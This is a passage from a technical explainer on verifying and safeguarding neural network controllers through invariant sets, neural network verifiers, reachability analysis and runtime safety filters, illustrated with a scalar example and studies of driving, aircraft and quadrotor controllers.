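If b = 1, these inequalities force y = z, and if b = 0, they force y = 0. With one such variable for each unit, the query becomes a mixed-integer linear program, for which standard solvers exist. A unit whose input cannot change sign over the region needs no such variable. In controller A, the first unit's input stays between 0.25 and 1.75 and the second's between −1.75 and −0.25, so neither needs one. The query is then an ordinary linear program, and solving it shows that 1.2x + π(x) reaches 2.25.

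Satisfiability solvers treat the same choices as a logic problem. The solver guesses whether each unit in a subset is active, uses linear arithmetic to check that the guesses are consistent, and backtracks if they are not. It also records the failed combination so that it never tries it again. NeuralSAT, which came second in the 2025 competition, works this way.

Both kinds of solver can be slow, because k units that may change sign have up to 2ᵏ combinations of signs. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues note in *Clip-and-Verify* that the problem is NP-complete, so probably no method is fast on every network.

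*Bound propagation* is much faster but only approximate. It passes upper and lower bounds through the network layer by layer. With plain intervals, 1.2x lies within ±3 and controller A's output within ±0.75, so their sum lies within ±3.75. The true range is ±2.25. Intervals overestimate it because they don't capture that both terms depend on the same x and that the second always opposes the first. Better tools bound each quantity by linear functions of x instead of constants, which for controller A gives exactly 0.9x. If the upper bound does not exceed the limit, the property holds. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive, because the bound may be too loose.

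*Branch and bound* deals with loose bounds by cutting the problem into pieces. Take a second network that returns −0.6x, clipped to between −1 and 1. To show that 1.2x + π(x) never exceeds 2, a verifier using only intervals could proceed as follows:

| States | Upper bound on 1.2x + π(x) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| −2.5 to 2.5 | 4 | split |
| −2.5 to 0 | 1 | proved |
| 0 to 2.5 | 3 | split |
| 0 to 1.25 | 1.5 | proved |
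| 1.25 to 2.5 | 2.25 | split |
| 1.25 to 1.875 | 1.5 | proved |
| 1.875 to 2.5 | 2 | proved |

Three splits are enough, and by symmetry the other face takes three more. This network therefore passes.

The last bound in the table equals the limit. At x = 2.5 the only admissible input is −1, so a network must return exactly −1 there to pass, and a verifier that rounds its numbers may be unable to confirm that it does. Testing against a slightly smaller invariant set helps. If the set is |x| ≤ 2.4, any input from −1 to −0.98 is admissible at x = 2.4.

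A verifier can split either the range of the network's inputs, as here, or the cases of a single unit (active or inactive). Controllers often have only a few inputs, so splitting the inputs is attractive. PyRAT, which came third in the 2025 competition, splits inputs for small networks and units for larger ones. α,β-CROWN, which won every competition from 2021 to 2025, combines linear bounds with both kinds of splitting. It also adjusts the slopes of its bounds to make them as tight as possible, processes many pieces in parallel on a graphics card, and uses the mixed-integer encoding for some smaller networks.

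### Proved, counterexample, unknown

A verifier can return a counterexample, "proved" or "unknown". Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on that state, but a verdict of "proved" is only as reliable as the program that produced it. "Unknown" means that the verifier ran out of time or that its bounds were too loose. Some verifiers are *complete* for ReLU networks, meaning that they would always reach one of the other two verdicts if they had unlimited time. For a user who needs a guarantee, "unknown" is as bad as a failure, even though the network may be safe.

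The competition's scoring reflects this difference. According to Kaulen and colleagues, a tool gains 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gains nothing for "unknown", and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. When tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply the counterexample, and the organisers run the network on it. In one set of benchmark problems, every instance contains counterexamples placed where the usual search methods have trouble finding them, so a tool that reports "proved" there very likely has a bug. Not every tool always gives a proof. SobolBox samples the inputs and can report that a property holds without proving it, and NNV has an option for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

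The networks in the 2025 benchmarks ranged from about a hundred parameters to 138 million. The largest is an image classifier, and its size is a poor guide to what is possible for controllers because the queries about it concern only small changes to individual pictures. An invariant-set test lets the state range over the whole set, which covers far more of the network's input space, so many more units can change sign. The competition's control problems use much smaller networks. Those of ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, have 300 ReLU units and five inputs. Those in a benchmark on safety certificates for control systems have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs. Methods for such problems are still improving. The developers of α,β-CROWN report that verifying stability certificates took less than half as long with the method of Zhou and colleagues, which discards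 parts of the input region that cannot contain a counterexample.

### Seven driving controllers

*Compositional code-level safety verification for automated driving controllers* (Nenchev, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) applies the one-step test to the program code of four cruise controllers and three lane-keeping controllers, using a framework called CoCoSaFe.

For cruise control, the state is the car's speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. The controller chooses an acceleration between −4 and 2 m/s², and the disturbance is the acceleration of the car ahead, between −2 and 1 m/s². The gap must stay above 5 metres and above the distance the car covers in 0.8 seconds. For lane keeping, the state is the car's heading and its distance from the centre of the lane, which must not exceed 2 metres. The controller chooses the curvature of the car's path, and the disturbance is the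 direction of the road.

Cruise control and lane keeping affect each other, since a bend limits the safe speed and the speed changes how the car responds to steering. To handle this, Nenchev and colleagues divided the range of curvatures into ten segments and the range of speeds into thirteen, with a separate polytope for each. The cruise-control polytopes had between 79 and 546 faces and took up to six minutes each to compute. The lane-keeping ones had between 8 and 74 faces and took about half a minute.

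For conventional code, the framework uses a *bounded model checker*, a program that explores every path through the code up to a fixed number of loop repetitions. The checker considers every state in the set and every allowed disturbance, runs the controller once, and checks whether the next state is in the set. This requires only one time step, whereas earlier work used model checkers to follow a controller over many steps, and the running time grew roughly exponentially with the number of steps. The checker also finds ordinary programming errors, such as numbers too large for their memory location.

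One of the cruise controllers was a neural network with three inputs and a single hidden layer of 30 ReLU units, trained on recorded driving and on simulated runs. Even for this small network, the model checker reached its one-hour time limit on every set. Nenchev and colleagues therefore divided the task into three steps:

1. Run the model checker on the complete controller, with the real network, for a few individual states. They used two.
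2. Replace the network with a tiny one that has the same inputs and outputs (three hidden units with random parameters), and run the model checker on the code that loads and evaluates it.
3. Give the real network to a neural network verifier, with the polytope as the input constraint and the one-step condition as the output constraint.

The verifier, Marabou, needed one minute for the third step. All three together took 21.4 minutes.

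| Controller | Task | Verdict | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching proportional | Cruise | counterexample | 3.0 |
| Nonlinear (Intelligent Driver Model) | Cruise | counterexample | 5.1 |
| Model-predictive | Cruise | proved | 6.1 |
| Neural network | Cruise | counterexample | 21.4 |
| Proportional-integral | Lane | counterexample | 2.5 |
| Geometric (Stanley) | Lane | counterexample | 4.9 |
| Model-predictive | Lane | proved | 7.8 |

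The study thus includes only one neural controller, and that one failed. None of the lane-keeping controllers was a network.

In all the cruise-control counterexamples, the car ahead brakes hard, the gap is short, and the controller does not brake enough. The proportional controller brakes only slightly, but the nonlinear controller and the network brake almost as hard as they can. The last two cases resemble the edge of the scalar set, where −1 is admissible and −0.99 is not. A test against the maximal robust set does not distinguish a narrow miss at the boundary from a gross error.

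Nenchev and colleagues attribute the failures largely to missing information. The two model-predictive controllers use the current value of the disturbance (the acceleration of the car ahead or the direction of the road) and explicitly account for the model and its limits. Knowing the disturbance before acting makes the condition easier to meet. Some failures were also easy to fix. The geometric controller passed after they raised its tuning parameter from 2 to 4.

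The choice of set also affects whether a controller passes. A preliminary version of the framework, from 2024, covered only cruise control and used smaller and simpler sets. The nonlinear controller passed against the smallest of these and failed against the larger ones, which contain more states where the controller could fail. But a smaller set can also cause a failure, because the next state must fall within a smaller region. In the scalar system, the network that returns −0.6x passes for every interval |x| ≤ c with c between 1.25 and 2.5. It fails for |x| ≤ 1 because the state can go from 1 to 1.1, which is outside the interval.

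The first two steps of the neural procedure are thorough tests, but they do not prove that the code is correct with the real network. The framework also assumes perfect sensors. Some verifiers ignore the rounding errors that occur when the network runs on a computer, so a property that holds by a very small margin may fail in practice.

### Sets with curved boundaries

Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the exact boundary of a car's safe set is curved. But most verifiers accept only linear constraints. One can either approximate the set by a polytope, as CoCoSaFe does, or find a way to verify nonlinear constraints, as *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) does.

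*Differential dynamic logic* is a formal language for proving statements about systems that combine a controller's discrete decisions with continuous motion. The proof starts from a *control envelope*, which describes all the actions a controller may take in each state. A person then uses a theorem prover to prove in the logic that every controller that stays within the envelope is safe forever.

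Their running example is a car that follows another at constant speed. Let p be the gap, v the rate at which the gap changes, and B the strongest braking. The proof uses the condition

p > 0 and 2Bp ≥ v²,

which means that the gap is long enough for the car to brake without a collision. The controller decides at least once every T seconds. It may always brake fully. It may hold its speed if the condition will still be true after T seconds. It may choose any other acceleration if the condition will be true after T seconds and the cars do not touch in between.

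This is the one-step argument in another notation. The condition on p and v corresponds to the invariant set C, and the permitted actions to the admissible inputs. The proof also covers the motion between decisions, which a discrete-time polytope does not. A program then turns the envelope into a formula that relates the state to the chosen action. The query is whether the network's action violates this formula at any state that satisfies the invariant. Teuber and colleagues prove that if there is no such state, the envelope's guarantee holds for the network for unlimited time.

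To answer such queries with existing tools, they built a procedure called Mosaic:

1. Enclose each curved constraint between piecewise linear ones.
2. Divide the input region so that each part has a linear query of the standard form.
3. Run an ordinary verifier on each part and collect every *counterexample region*, a polytope in which no ReLU unit changes sign, so that the network is a single linear formula there.
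4. Put that formula into the original curved constraints, and use an exact solver to decide whether the region contains a real counterexample or only one that the approximation created.

The fourth step makes the method complete, and its difficulty depends on the number of inputs, not on the size of the network. The second step can greatly reduce the number of queries. For one aircraft network, writing out all the combinations of conditions could have produced up to 39 trillion queries, but Mosaic needed about 19,000.

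For the car-following example, Teuber and colleagues trained networks with 128 and 256 ReLU units. The analysis took between 47 and 300 seconds. The larger network output an unsafe action for about 3% of its inputs. After further training, with some runs started inside the counterexample regions, it passed everywhere except at gaps below 0.08, where an emergency brake could take over.

The largest case study concerned an aircraft collision-avoidance system that tells pilots to climb or descend. The system uses a separate network, with 270 ReLU units, for each previous instruction. Teuber and colleagues analysed eight of these networks for an intruder in level flight, using an envelope that other researchers had already proved safe. The analysis left out the "clear of conflict" advisory. They proved two networks safe, in about 20 minutes each. One of these proofs needed the fourth step of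 Mosaic because the linear approximation alone had produced false counterexamples. The other six networks were unsafe, and listing all their counterexample regions took about four to five and a half hours per network. In one counterexample, the network told the pilot to climb and then reversed the instruction, which led to a near collision six seconds later.

In a third study, a network steered an airship around obstacles in gusty wind and did not crash once in 30,000 simulated steps. The verifier nevertheless found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. These actions lead to a collision only under particular sequences of gusts, which the simulation's random wind almost never produced. They count as failures because the guarantee must hold for every allowed gust. How much they matter in operation depends on whether real wind behaves like the simulated wind, which cannot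 be determined from the proof.

The main drawback of this approach is that someone must first find and prove the envelope. Network size is another limit. In 2024, Teuber and colleagues considered their 270 units to be at the frontier for properties that cover a network's whole input range.

### Following the loop through time

*Closed-loop reachability* computes, step by step, all the states that the network and the plant can reach together. It needs no invariant set, and it proves safety for a fixed number of steps from a given set of initial states.

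Suppose the scalar system starts in |x| ≤ 0.5 under controller A. An exact computation would show that the state stays within ±8 for 19 steps, but a constant disturbance of +0.5 takes it past 8 at step 20. A 19-step analysis would therefore approve controller A, even though the one-step test rejects it.

Approximation causes the opposite problem. From the same start, the network that returns −0.6x always keeps the state within |x| ≤ 1.25. But if a program uses plain intervals at every step, each step enlarges the previous overestimate. The half-widths of its regions are 0.5, 1.4, 3.0, 5.1, 7.6 and 10.7, so after five steps it can no longer rule out a violation. Branch and bound with the same intervals proved this network safe for all time, because a one-step test starts from the exact set and its errors don't accumulate.

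Real tools keep track of how the control input depends on the state, so their regions grow much more slowly, but they meet the same difficulty. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe how four such tools did on twelve benchmark problems. On a cruise-control problem, all four proved within four seconds that the car keeps a safe distance. The problem covers five seconds of driving, and the car's initial speed varies only between 30 and 30.2 metres per second. Other problems were harder:

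- A spacecraft had to respect a speed limit for 40 seconds while docking. In simulations it appeared stable, but the region that one tool computed grew out of control, and no tool solved the problem. Another tool found a proof after halving the range of initial speeds.
- A controller had to balance a pole on a cart, with 500 decisions in ten seconds. The only proof covered initial ranges 40% as wide as the original ones.
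- For a quadrotor with twelve state variables, one tool found a proof in 33 seconds. A second needed almost an hour, after dividing the initial states into 1,024 parts. A third succeeded only with initial ranges a hundred times narrower.

None of the networks had more than a thousand units. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that repeated interaction between the network and the plant may cause much of the difficulty.

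The quadrotor also shows what reachability can do that an invariant-set test often cannot. Exact polytope methods become difficult to use beyond about five state variables, so there may be no good invariant set to test against. Reachability also examines only states the system might reach from the given start, so it raises no alarm about parts of the set that the system never enters. It can also prove that the system reaches a goal, which invariance alone cannot.

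Teuber and colleagues compared the two approaches on their car-following network, giving four reachability tools 0.009% of the states that their own method covers. One tool took 711 seconds to prove safety for a tenth of a second of driving, and the other three reached no verdict. Their own method took 124 seconds to cover the whole region for an unlimited time. The comparison favours their method somewhat, because the 124 seconds exclude the work of proving the envelope, and the tools date from 2022. But faster tools would not solve a second problem. To show by reachability that the system never leaves the invariant set, they had to approximate the set's curved boundary. Including states just outside the boundary produced violations at once. Leaving out states just inside it removed the ones where errors are most likely, and the tool then verified even the network known to be unsafe.

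### Looking for the network's own invariant set

A forward invariant set, which the system never leaves under the given network, also gives a guarantee for unlimited time. The query is the same as before, except that a candidate set replaces C. The candidate need not include every state that some other controller could keep safe. For example, the earlier network that returns 0 beyond |x| = 2 fails on |x| ≤ 2.5 but passes on |x| ≤ 2.

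Finding the candidate is the hard part. In 2024, Teuber and colleagues knew of no such method that scaled beyond about 30 units in a comparable setting. Song and colleagues later showed that the search is practical for some networks. When it fails, however, the user cannot tell whether the network is unsafe or the search tried the wrong shapes. Under controller A, no set of safe states is forward invariant, because from every state some sequence of allowed disturbances eventually drives the system out. A search would try one candidate after another without revealing this, whereas the test against the maximal robust set returns x = 2.3 and the input needed there.

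## How is the set enforced while the controller trains or runs?

Controller A fails the offline test only at states with |x| above 2.22. An engineer could retrain it or instead add a *safety filter*, a component between the network and the plant that corrects inadmissible outputs. At every step, the filter computes which inputs are admissible at the measured state. If the network's output is one of them, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise, it applies the nearest admissible input.

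For a linear plant and a polytope C, the filter solves this problem at each state x:

minimise ‖u − π(x)‖² over u, subject to HᵢAx + HᵢBu ≤ hᵢ − wᵢ for every face i, and u within the input limits.

The constraints are the same as in the offline test, except that a free input u replaces the network's output. Because x is known when the problem is solved, the constraints are linear in u, and the problem is a *quadratic program* with one unknown per plant input. The network's size does not matter, because only its output at x enters the problem.

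At x = 2.3 in the scalar system, controller A outputs −0.69, which violates the constraint |2.76 + u| ≤ 2, so the filter applies the nearest admissible input, −0.76. If the disturbance is then +0.5, the state moves to exactly 2.5, where the filter applies −1.

Because C is robust controlled invariant, the program has a solution at every state in C, so the filtered network is safe from any start in C, whatever the network returns. When controller A runs alone, a constant disturbance of +0.5 drives the state from 0.5 to beyond 8. With the filter, the state under the same disturbance reaches 2.5 at step 6 and stays there.

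At run time, each correction of an inadmissible output is an alarm. It gives the same information as a verifier's counterexample, but the filter checks only the states that the system visits. If the system starts in C, a network that passes the offline test never triggers the filter. A network that fails the test may still run for years without a correction if the system never reaches the states where it fails. A correction also doesn't show that an accident was coming. At x = 2.3, for example, controller A's own output would have taken the state out of the set only if the disturbance had exceeded 0.43.

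The filter's corrections can also keep the controller from completing its task. If an obstacle stands between a robot and its goal, the filter may stop the robot in front of the obstacle and leave it there. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, explain that adding a filter to a well-behaved controller can create new resting points, cycles or unbounded trajectories. They tuned a linear controller and its filter together, which removed resting points that had trapped the system away from its goal in simulated obstacle courses. The filter kept the system in the safe set throughout.

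### Projection inside the network

The same quadratic program can serve as the last layer of the network, so that the network trains with the correction in place. One use is imitating *model predictive control* (MPC), which plans a sequence of future inputs at every step but applies only the first. MPC respects constraints, but its planning can be too slow for a fast plant. A network trained on its decisions is faster but may violate the constraints without the correction.

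Winqvist, Venkitaraman and Wahlberg (2020), in *On Training and Evaluation of Neural Network Approaches for Model Predictive Control*, added a projection layer to a neural network trained to imitate MPC. Their smallest example has two states, a position and a velocity, both limited to ±5, and one input limited to ±2. They computed the maximal controlled invariant set, sampled training states from it, and used an MPC solver to find the right input for each. The projection layer moves the network's output to the nearest input that respects the limits and keeps the next state in the set. Their plant has no disturbance, so the constraints need no tightening. A plain network with the same hidden layers doesn't guarantee that its inputs meet these constraints, even if it imitates the training data well.

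The projection needs an invariant set only because the plant has limits on its state. *Efficient representation and approximation of model predictive control laws via deep learning* (2018) points out that if only the inputs are limited, with simple upper and lower bounds, the projection just clips the output. The same paper notes that training data can also supply the set. An exact MPC law for a linear plant divides the state space into polytopes, and the convex hull of all their corners is controlled invariant.

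Projection makes training harder because it can prevent the network from learning from its errors. Suppose that at x = 2.3 the MPC input is −0.9 and the network returns −0.3. The projected output is −0.76, which is still wrong by 0.14. A slightly different output, such as −0.31, would also be projected to −0.76, so the derivative of the error with respect to the network's output is zero and this training example gives no correction. With several inputs, projection removes the part of the gradient perpendicular to the boundary of the admissible inputs and keeps the part along it.

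In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this effect *action aliasing* and study it in reinforcement learning, where a controller learns from rewards instead of from an expert's decisions. A designer can make the projection part of the network and differentiate through it, or treat it as part of the environment. In the second arrangement, a *critic* (another network, which estimates future reward) must learn from experience that many outputs lead to the same result. Markgraf and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, both arrangements have the same optimal values, so they differ only in how learning proceeds. In their experiments, which used robust controlled invariant sets, aliasing did more harm when the projection was part of the network.

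The usual remedy is to add a penalty proportional to the size of the correction. In the example above, the penalty pulls the output from −0.3 towards −0.76, where the ordinary error can take effect again. With a suitable penalty, projecting inside the network matched or outperformed the other arrangement on a range of tasks.

Treating the filter as part of the environment does not always prevent training from stalling. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, found that 4 of 10 training runs stalled completely because the critic had become flat. Penalizing the filter's corrections removed the stalls. The penalty also discourages the network from relying on the filter, which should reduce alarms when the controller runs.

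### Building the robustness into the imitated controller

Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, use neither a filter nor a projection. They design the MPC so that an imperfect copy of it is still safe:

1. Choose a bound ε on the difference between the network's output and the MPC's.
2. Treat this difference as a disturbance on the input, and tighten the MPC's constraints to allow for it.
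3. Train the network on enough MPC decisions to guarantee the bound.

The last step relies on *Lipschitz constants*, which limit how fast a function's output can change with its input. Suppose the network's error is at most e at every training state, and every other state is within a distance r of a suitable training state. Then the error is at most e + (L₁ + L₂)r everywhere, where L₁ and L₂ are the Lipschitz constants of the MPC and the network.

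Alsmeier and colleagues tested the method on a simulated chemical reactor with four states and one input. They allowed an error of 0.05, a tenth of the input range. With e = 0.01 and Lipschitz constants of about 3.15 and 3.5, this tolerance required a spacing r of about 0.006, which meant 6.4 million training points. The network violated no constraints in 100 runs of 160 steps each. Its average computing time was 0.59 milliseconds, about 35 times faster than the MPC's 20.73 milliseconds.

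This approach guarantees safety over a smaller region. If a network for the scalar system may be wrong by up to 0.1, the controller it imitates must keep its own input within ±0.9 and withstand an effective disturbance of 0.6. The maximal robust set then shrinks from |x| ≤ 2.5 to |x| ≤ 1.5. If the error is at most 0.01, the set is |x| ≤ 2.4. A filter keeps the full set however inaccurate the network is. For a drone with a 30-step plan, Alsmeier and colleagues found that the tightening removed 31% of the permitted altitude range and 37% of the velocity range by the end of the plan.

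Much of this margin may go unused, since the largest error in the reactor runs was less than a fiftieth of the allowed error. The guarantee also needs a reliable bound on how fast the MPC's output changes, which for the reactor was estimated from 10,000 sample points. The training states must cover the whole set, so their number grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

### Backup plans and barrier functions

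When a plant has too many states for a large explicit invariant set, a *predictive safety filter* can use a small one, called the *terminal set*. At every step, the filter searches for a sequence of inputs that keeps the plant within all constraints and brings it into the terminal set after T steps, with the first input as close as possible to the network's output. It applies that first input and then plans again.

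Without disturbances, a feasible plan at one step guarantees a feasible plan at the next, because the filter can reuse the rest of the old plan and add an input that keeps the state in the terminal set. The states that have a feasible plan therefore form an invariant set, although nobody has computed it. Didier and Zeilinger (2024), in *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems*, describe the predictive filter as a way of enlarging a known invariant set.

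Suppose the terminal set for the scalar system is |x| ≤ 0.5. If the plan can react to disturbances as they occur, a horizon of T steps covers the same states as T rounds of the inside-out iteration, so ten steps cover |x| ≤ 2.18. If the inputs are fixed in advance, two disturbances in a row can move the state up to 1.1 from its predicted value, so no plan of two or more steps can guarantee that the state ends in the terminal set.

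*Safety Filter Design for Neural Network Systems via Convex Optimization* (Chen, Chee and colleagues, 2023) presents a predictive filter with reactive plans for plants whose model is partly a neural network. The filter bounds the plant network between linear functions along the predicted path and treats the gap as an extra disturbance, which gives a convex problem whose size doesn't depend on the network's size. But the paper provides no invariant terminal set for such a plant, so the filter certifies safety only up to the end of each plan, and only when it can meet all the constraints without relaxing them.

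*Barrier-function filters* look only one step ahead. They limit how far the barrier function h, which is non-negative exactly in the safe region, may fall in that step:

h(x(t+1)) ≥ (1 − s)h(x(t)), with s between 0 and 1.

The controller may use up at most a fraction s of the remaining margin in one step, so with s = 1 the state only has to stay in the region.

The methods differ mainly in how they divide the computation. The table draws on the comparisons by Schoellig and colleagues and by Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025), in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*.

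| Filter | Needed offline | Solved at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit set | An invariant set | A membership check, or a small quadratic program |
| Hamilton-Jacobi | A value function, usually on a grid | A one-step problem that uses the stored values |
| Barrier function | A function h that meets the barrier condition | A one-step problem, convex for linear plants with a concave h |
| Predictive | A plant model and a small terminal set | A planning problem over T steps |

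### Intervening before it is necessary

A filter based on an explicit set does nothing until the state is about to leave the set, and then may intervene abruptly. A barrier function h makes the intervention smoother, but someone has to find a suitable one. Wabersich and colleagues obtain h directly from any convex invariant set that contains the origin in its interior. They scale the set about the origin until the state lies on its boundary, and subtract the scale factor from 1.

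For the scalar system, this gives h(x) = 1 − |x|/2.5. If the barrier condition must hold under the worst disturbance, it becomes

|1.2x + u| ≤ 2.5s − 0.5 + (1 − s)|x|.

With s = 1, the limit is 2, as before. With s = 0.5, it is 1.75 at x = 2, so the filter changes controller A's output there from −0.6 to −0.65, even though every input from −1 to −0.4 is admissible. The filter also starts correcting controller A at |x| = 1.875 instead of 2.22. These early corrections are not alarms in the sense used so far, and a log of all interventions would overstate how often the network's output was inadmissible. With s below 0.2, no input meets the condition at x = 0, because the disturbance alone can use up more margin than the condition allows.

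Wabersich and colleagues tested the filter on a real electric motor that needs a new input every 150 microseconds. They solved the quadratic program in advance for all states, which divided the problem into 127 regions, each with a simple formula. The filter needed at most 28.04 microseconds per step. Lower values of s, down to 0.2, made the filter intervene earlier and more smoothly.

Their method can also bring the system back after it has left its normal operating set. The designer computes a robust set against an artificial disturbance and keeps normal operation within a smaller copy of that set. Allowing recovery from farther outside the normal set requires tighter limits on normal operation. For example, suppose the scalar system has no real disturbance. With an artificial disturbance of up to 0.1, the filter can allow normal operation up to |x| = 4.4 and recover from 4.5. With one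 of up to 0.5, it can recover from states 0.5 outside the normal set, but normal operation must stay within |x| ≤ 2.

A simulation tested recovery on a chain of five pendulums with ten states and five inputs. The system started outside the normal set and received random commands, and the filter returned it to the set every time. An approximate robust set took about a second to compute, whereas a standard polytope method had not found the maximal set after 24 hours. The filter took 3.4 milliseconds per step on average.

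All the filters described so far keep the present correction small and ignore later ones, so a small correction now may lead to a state that needs much larger ones. Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, trained a network to estimate the total correction the filter will still have to make from a given state, measured as a sum of squared changes to the input. Their filter minimises the present correction plus a penalty for inputs that do too little to reduce this estimated total. The barrier condition stays a strict constraint, so a bad estimate can cause unnecessary corrections but can't make the system unsafe.

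The test used a simulated quadrotor that had to fly past two spherical obstacles to reach a goal, from 100 starting states not used in training.

| Filter | Mean total correction | Mean time per step (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier filter | 200.5 | 0.31 |
| Filter with learned future cost | 101.3 | 3.31 |
| Predictive filter, 15 steps | 83.8 | 24.97 |

The learned estimate cut the total correction by 49.5%, and two other networks trained from different random starting values cut it by 50.6% and 49.2%. In one run, the first command was admissible, so the ordinary filter passed it unchanged. The new filter altered it slightly, which helped reduce the total correction for the flight from 218.0 to 93.6. The smallest distance to an obstacle also grew from 6 to 22 centimetres.

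The total measures the size of the filter's corrections, so it doesn't show how many steps the filter altered. The obstacles were the same in training and testing. The estimate applies to one fixed controller, so a retrained controller would need a new estimate.

### When the guarantee lapses

If the system starts outside the maximal robust set, the quadratic program has no solution. Practical filters therefore relax the constraints and add a large penalty for any violation. A relaxed filter would apply −1 at x = 2.6 and bring the state to 2.12 plus the disturbance. The state returns to the set if the disturbance is at most 0.38, but not under a constant disturbance of +0.5.

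Didier and Zeilinger note that relaxing the constraints usually voids the guarantee once the system violates them. An earlier method partly restores it by computing the smallest violation any plan can achieve and requiring that amount to fall at every step. The system then returns to the safe set from a wider region, but the filter must solve two planning problems per step. Didier and Zeilinger replaced the computed violation with a trained approximation, so their filter looks only one step ahead. They tested it on simulated miniature race cars. Errors in the approximation weaken the guarantee, and the system may return only to the neighbourhood of the safe set.

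A disturbance larger than its bound can push the system out of the set during a run. At x = 2.5, a disturbance of 0.7 takes the state to 2.7 despite the strongest correction. The same disturbance near x = 0 leaves the state well inside the set.

An error in the plant model is harder to notice. If the actuator of the scalar system delivers only 90% of the input, the true maximal robust set is |x| ≤ 2. The filter still lets |x| reach 2.5, where its strongest correction is too weak for the worst disturbance. A supervisor can warn when a new state differs from the prediction by more than 0.5, but by then the system may already be outside the set from which it can recover.

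Learning makes this problem worse, because a controller in training moves towards states and inputs where nobody has checked the model. Kushwaha and Biron studied this with barrier filters whose plant model came from data. They chose a safety margin that covered 95% of the model's errors under the controller that had collected the data. On simulated quadrotors, the margin covered as little as 3% of the errors under the controllers then produced by reinforcement learning.

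They traced the failure to the way the data was collected. The original controller added so little random variation to its inputs that only about 3% of the inputs' variation was independent of the state. The fitting procedure could not separate the input's effect from the state's, and for one of the four motors it got the direction of the effect wrong. Adding more random variation during data collection raised the coverage to 88–96% on the quadrotor tasks. When they enlarged the margin without fixing the model, it became 5 to 13 times as large.

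Low coverage doesn't always lead to an accident, because an error matters only when the system is close to a constraint. Kushwaha and Biron therefore also tested the filter and the controller together on fresh simulated runs, which gives a statistical bound on the probability of an unsafe run without assuming the model is right. Of 120 controllers trained by other methods, 78 passed this test on their own and 114 passed with a filter added. On simulated walking and running tasks, the system broke its velocity limit on up to 2.4% of steps despite the filter.

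## When is a safety alarm false?

An alarm means that a network's output is inadmissible at some state in the invariant set. The alarm is false if the system would have stayed safe anyway, given its actual starting state and disturbances. The starting state and disturbances are not properties of the network, so the same alarm can be true in one application and false in another.

### What an alarm from the maximal set proves

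Suppose the test uses the exact maximal robust set, C_max, and the network's output u at a state x in C_max is inadmissible. Then either u violates the specification immediately, or some disturbance d in D takes the system to a state y = f(x, u, d) outside C_max.

If y lies outside C_max, then whatever controller acts from y onwards, some sequence of disturbances in D makes it fail. To prove this, suppose some controller could keep the system safe starting from y against every disturbance in D. The states that the system could visit under this controller would form a robust controlled invariant set, because at each of them the controller has an allowed input that keeps every possible next state in the set. C_max contains all such sets, so it would contain y, which contradicts the assumption that y lies outside it.

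An alarm from the exact maximal set C_max is therefore never false against an adversary who starts the system at x and can choose any disturbance in D. In *Synthesis-guided Adversarial Scenario Generation for Gray-box Feedback Control Systems with Sensing Imperfections*, Yang and Ozay (2021) describe a *dual game* in which the adversary chooses disturbances to force the system into the unsafe states. The computation starts from those states and repeatedly adds every state at which, for each input, some disturbance leads into the region found so far. Under mild compactness conditions, the region grows to fill everything outside C_max. At every step, the adversary then picks a disturbance that moves the system to a state added in an earlier round, until it reaches an unsafe state. Computing the region requires only a model of the plant, so the complexity of the network doesn't matter.

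Whether an alarm is false can depend heavily on D, the set of possible disturbances. Controller A, for example, returns −0.3x clipped to ±1. From x = 2.3, a disturbance of +0.5 takes the scalar system to 2.57. If the disturbance stays at +0.5, then fourteen steps later the state passes the safety limit of 8. Even a perfect controller that took over at 2.57 could only delay this until the twenty-fourth step after the takeover. The alarm at 2.3 is therefore true if such disturbances can occur.

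If disturbances never exceed 0.2, the maximal set is |x| ≤ 4, and controller A passes the check at every state in it. For |x| up to 3.33, the next state is at most 3.2. Beyond 3.33, the network applies the strongest correction, which keeps the state within 4 even when it starts at the edge. From 2.3, the next state is at most 2.27 and the system never goes beyond 2.3, so the alarm was false.

Controller A is safe forever from 2.3 if the disturbance bound is at most one third. Above that bound, some sequence of disturbances drives the system out of the safe set. With a bound of 0.4, the maximal set is now |x| ≤ 3, so the output at 2.3 is admissible. But this doesn't show that the controller is safe, because a constant disturbance of 0.4 moves the state to values near 3, where controller A's outputs are inadmissible.

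The proof assumes that the set used is exactly the maximal controlled invariant set, that the system can reach the flagged state, that the disturbance is worst-case, and that the network really produces the output being checked. If any assumption fails, the alarm may be false.

| Why the alarm is false | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The computed set is smaller than the maximal set | See whether the worst next state lies in a larger invariant set | Compute a larger set |
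| The system never reaches the flagged state | Prove that no run from the real starting states gets there | Test a set that contains the starting states and that the system never leaves |
| The dangerous disturbance never occurs | Compute the disturbance that causes the failure and compare it with recorded ones | Narrow the disturbance set, or give the controller preview |
| The verifier overestimates the range of the network's outputs | Run the network at the reported state | Tighten the bounds or split the region further |

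### The computed set is too small

The network that returns −0.6x passes the test on the maximal set but fails it on |x| ≤ 1, so an engineer who computed only the smaller set would get a false alarm.

An inner and an outer bound on the maximal set settle most such cases. For the scalar system, 20 rounds of the two iterations gave a half-width of 2.45 for the inner bound and 2.64 for the outer. If the worst next state is within 2.45, a suitable controller could still keep the system safe, so this output alone does no harm. If it is beyond 2.64, the alarm is true, because an adversarial disturbance could make the system unsafe whatever the controller does next.

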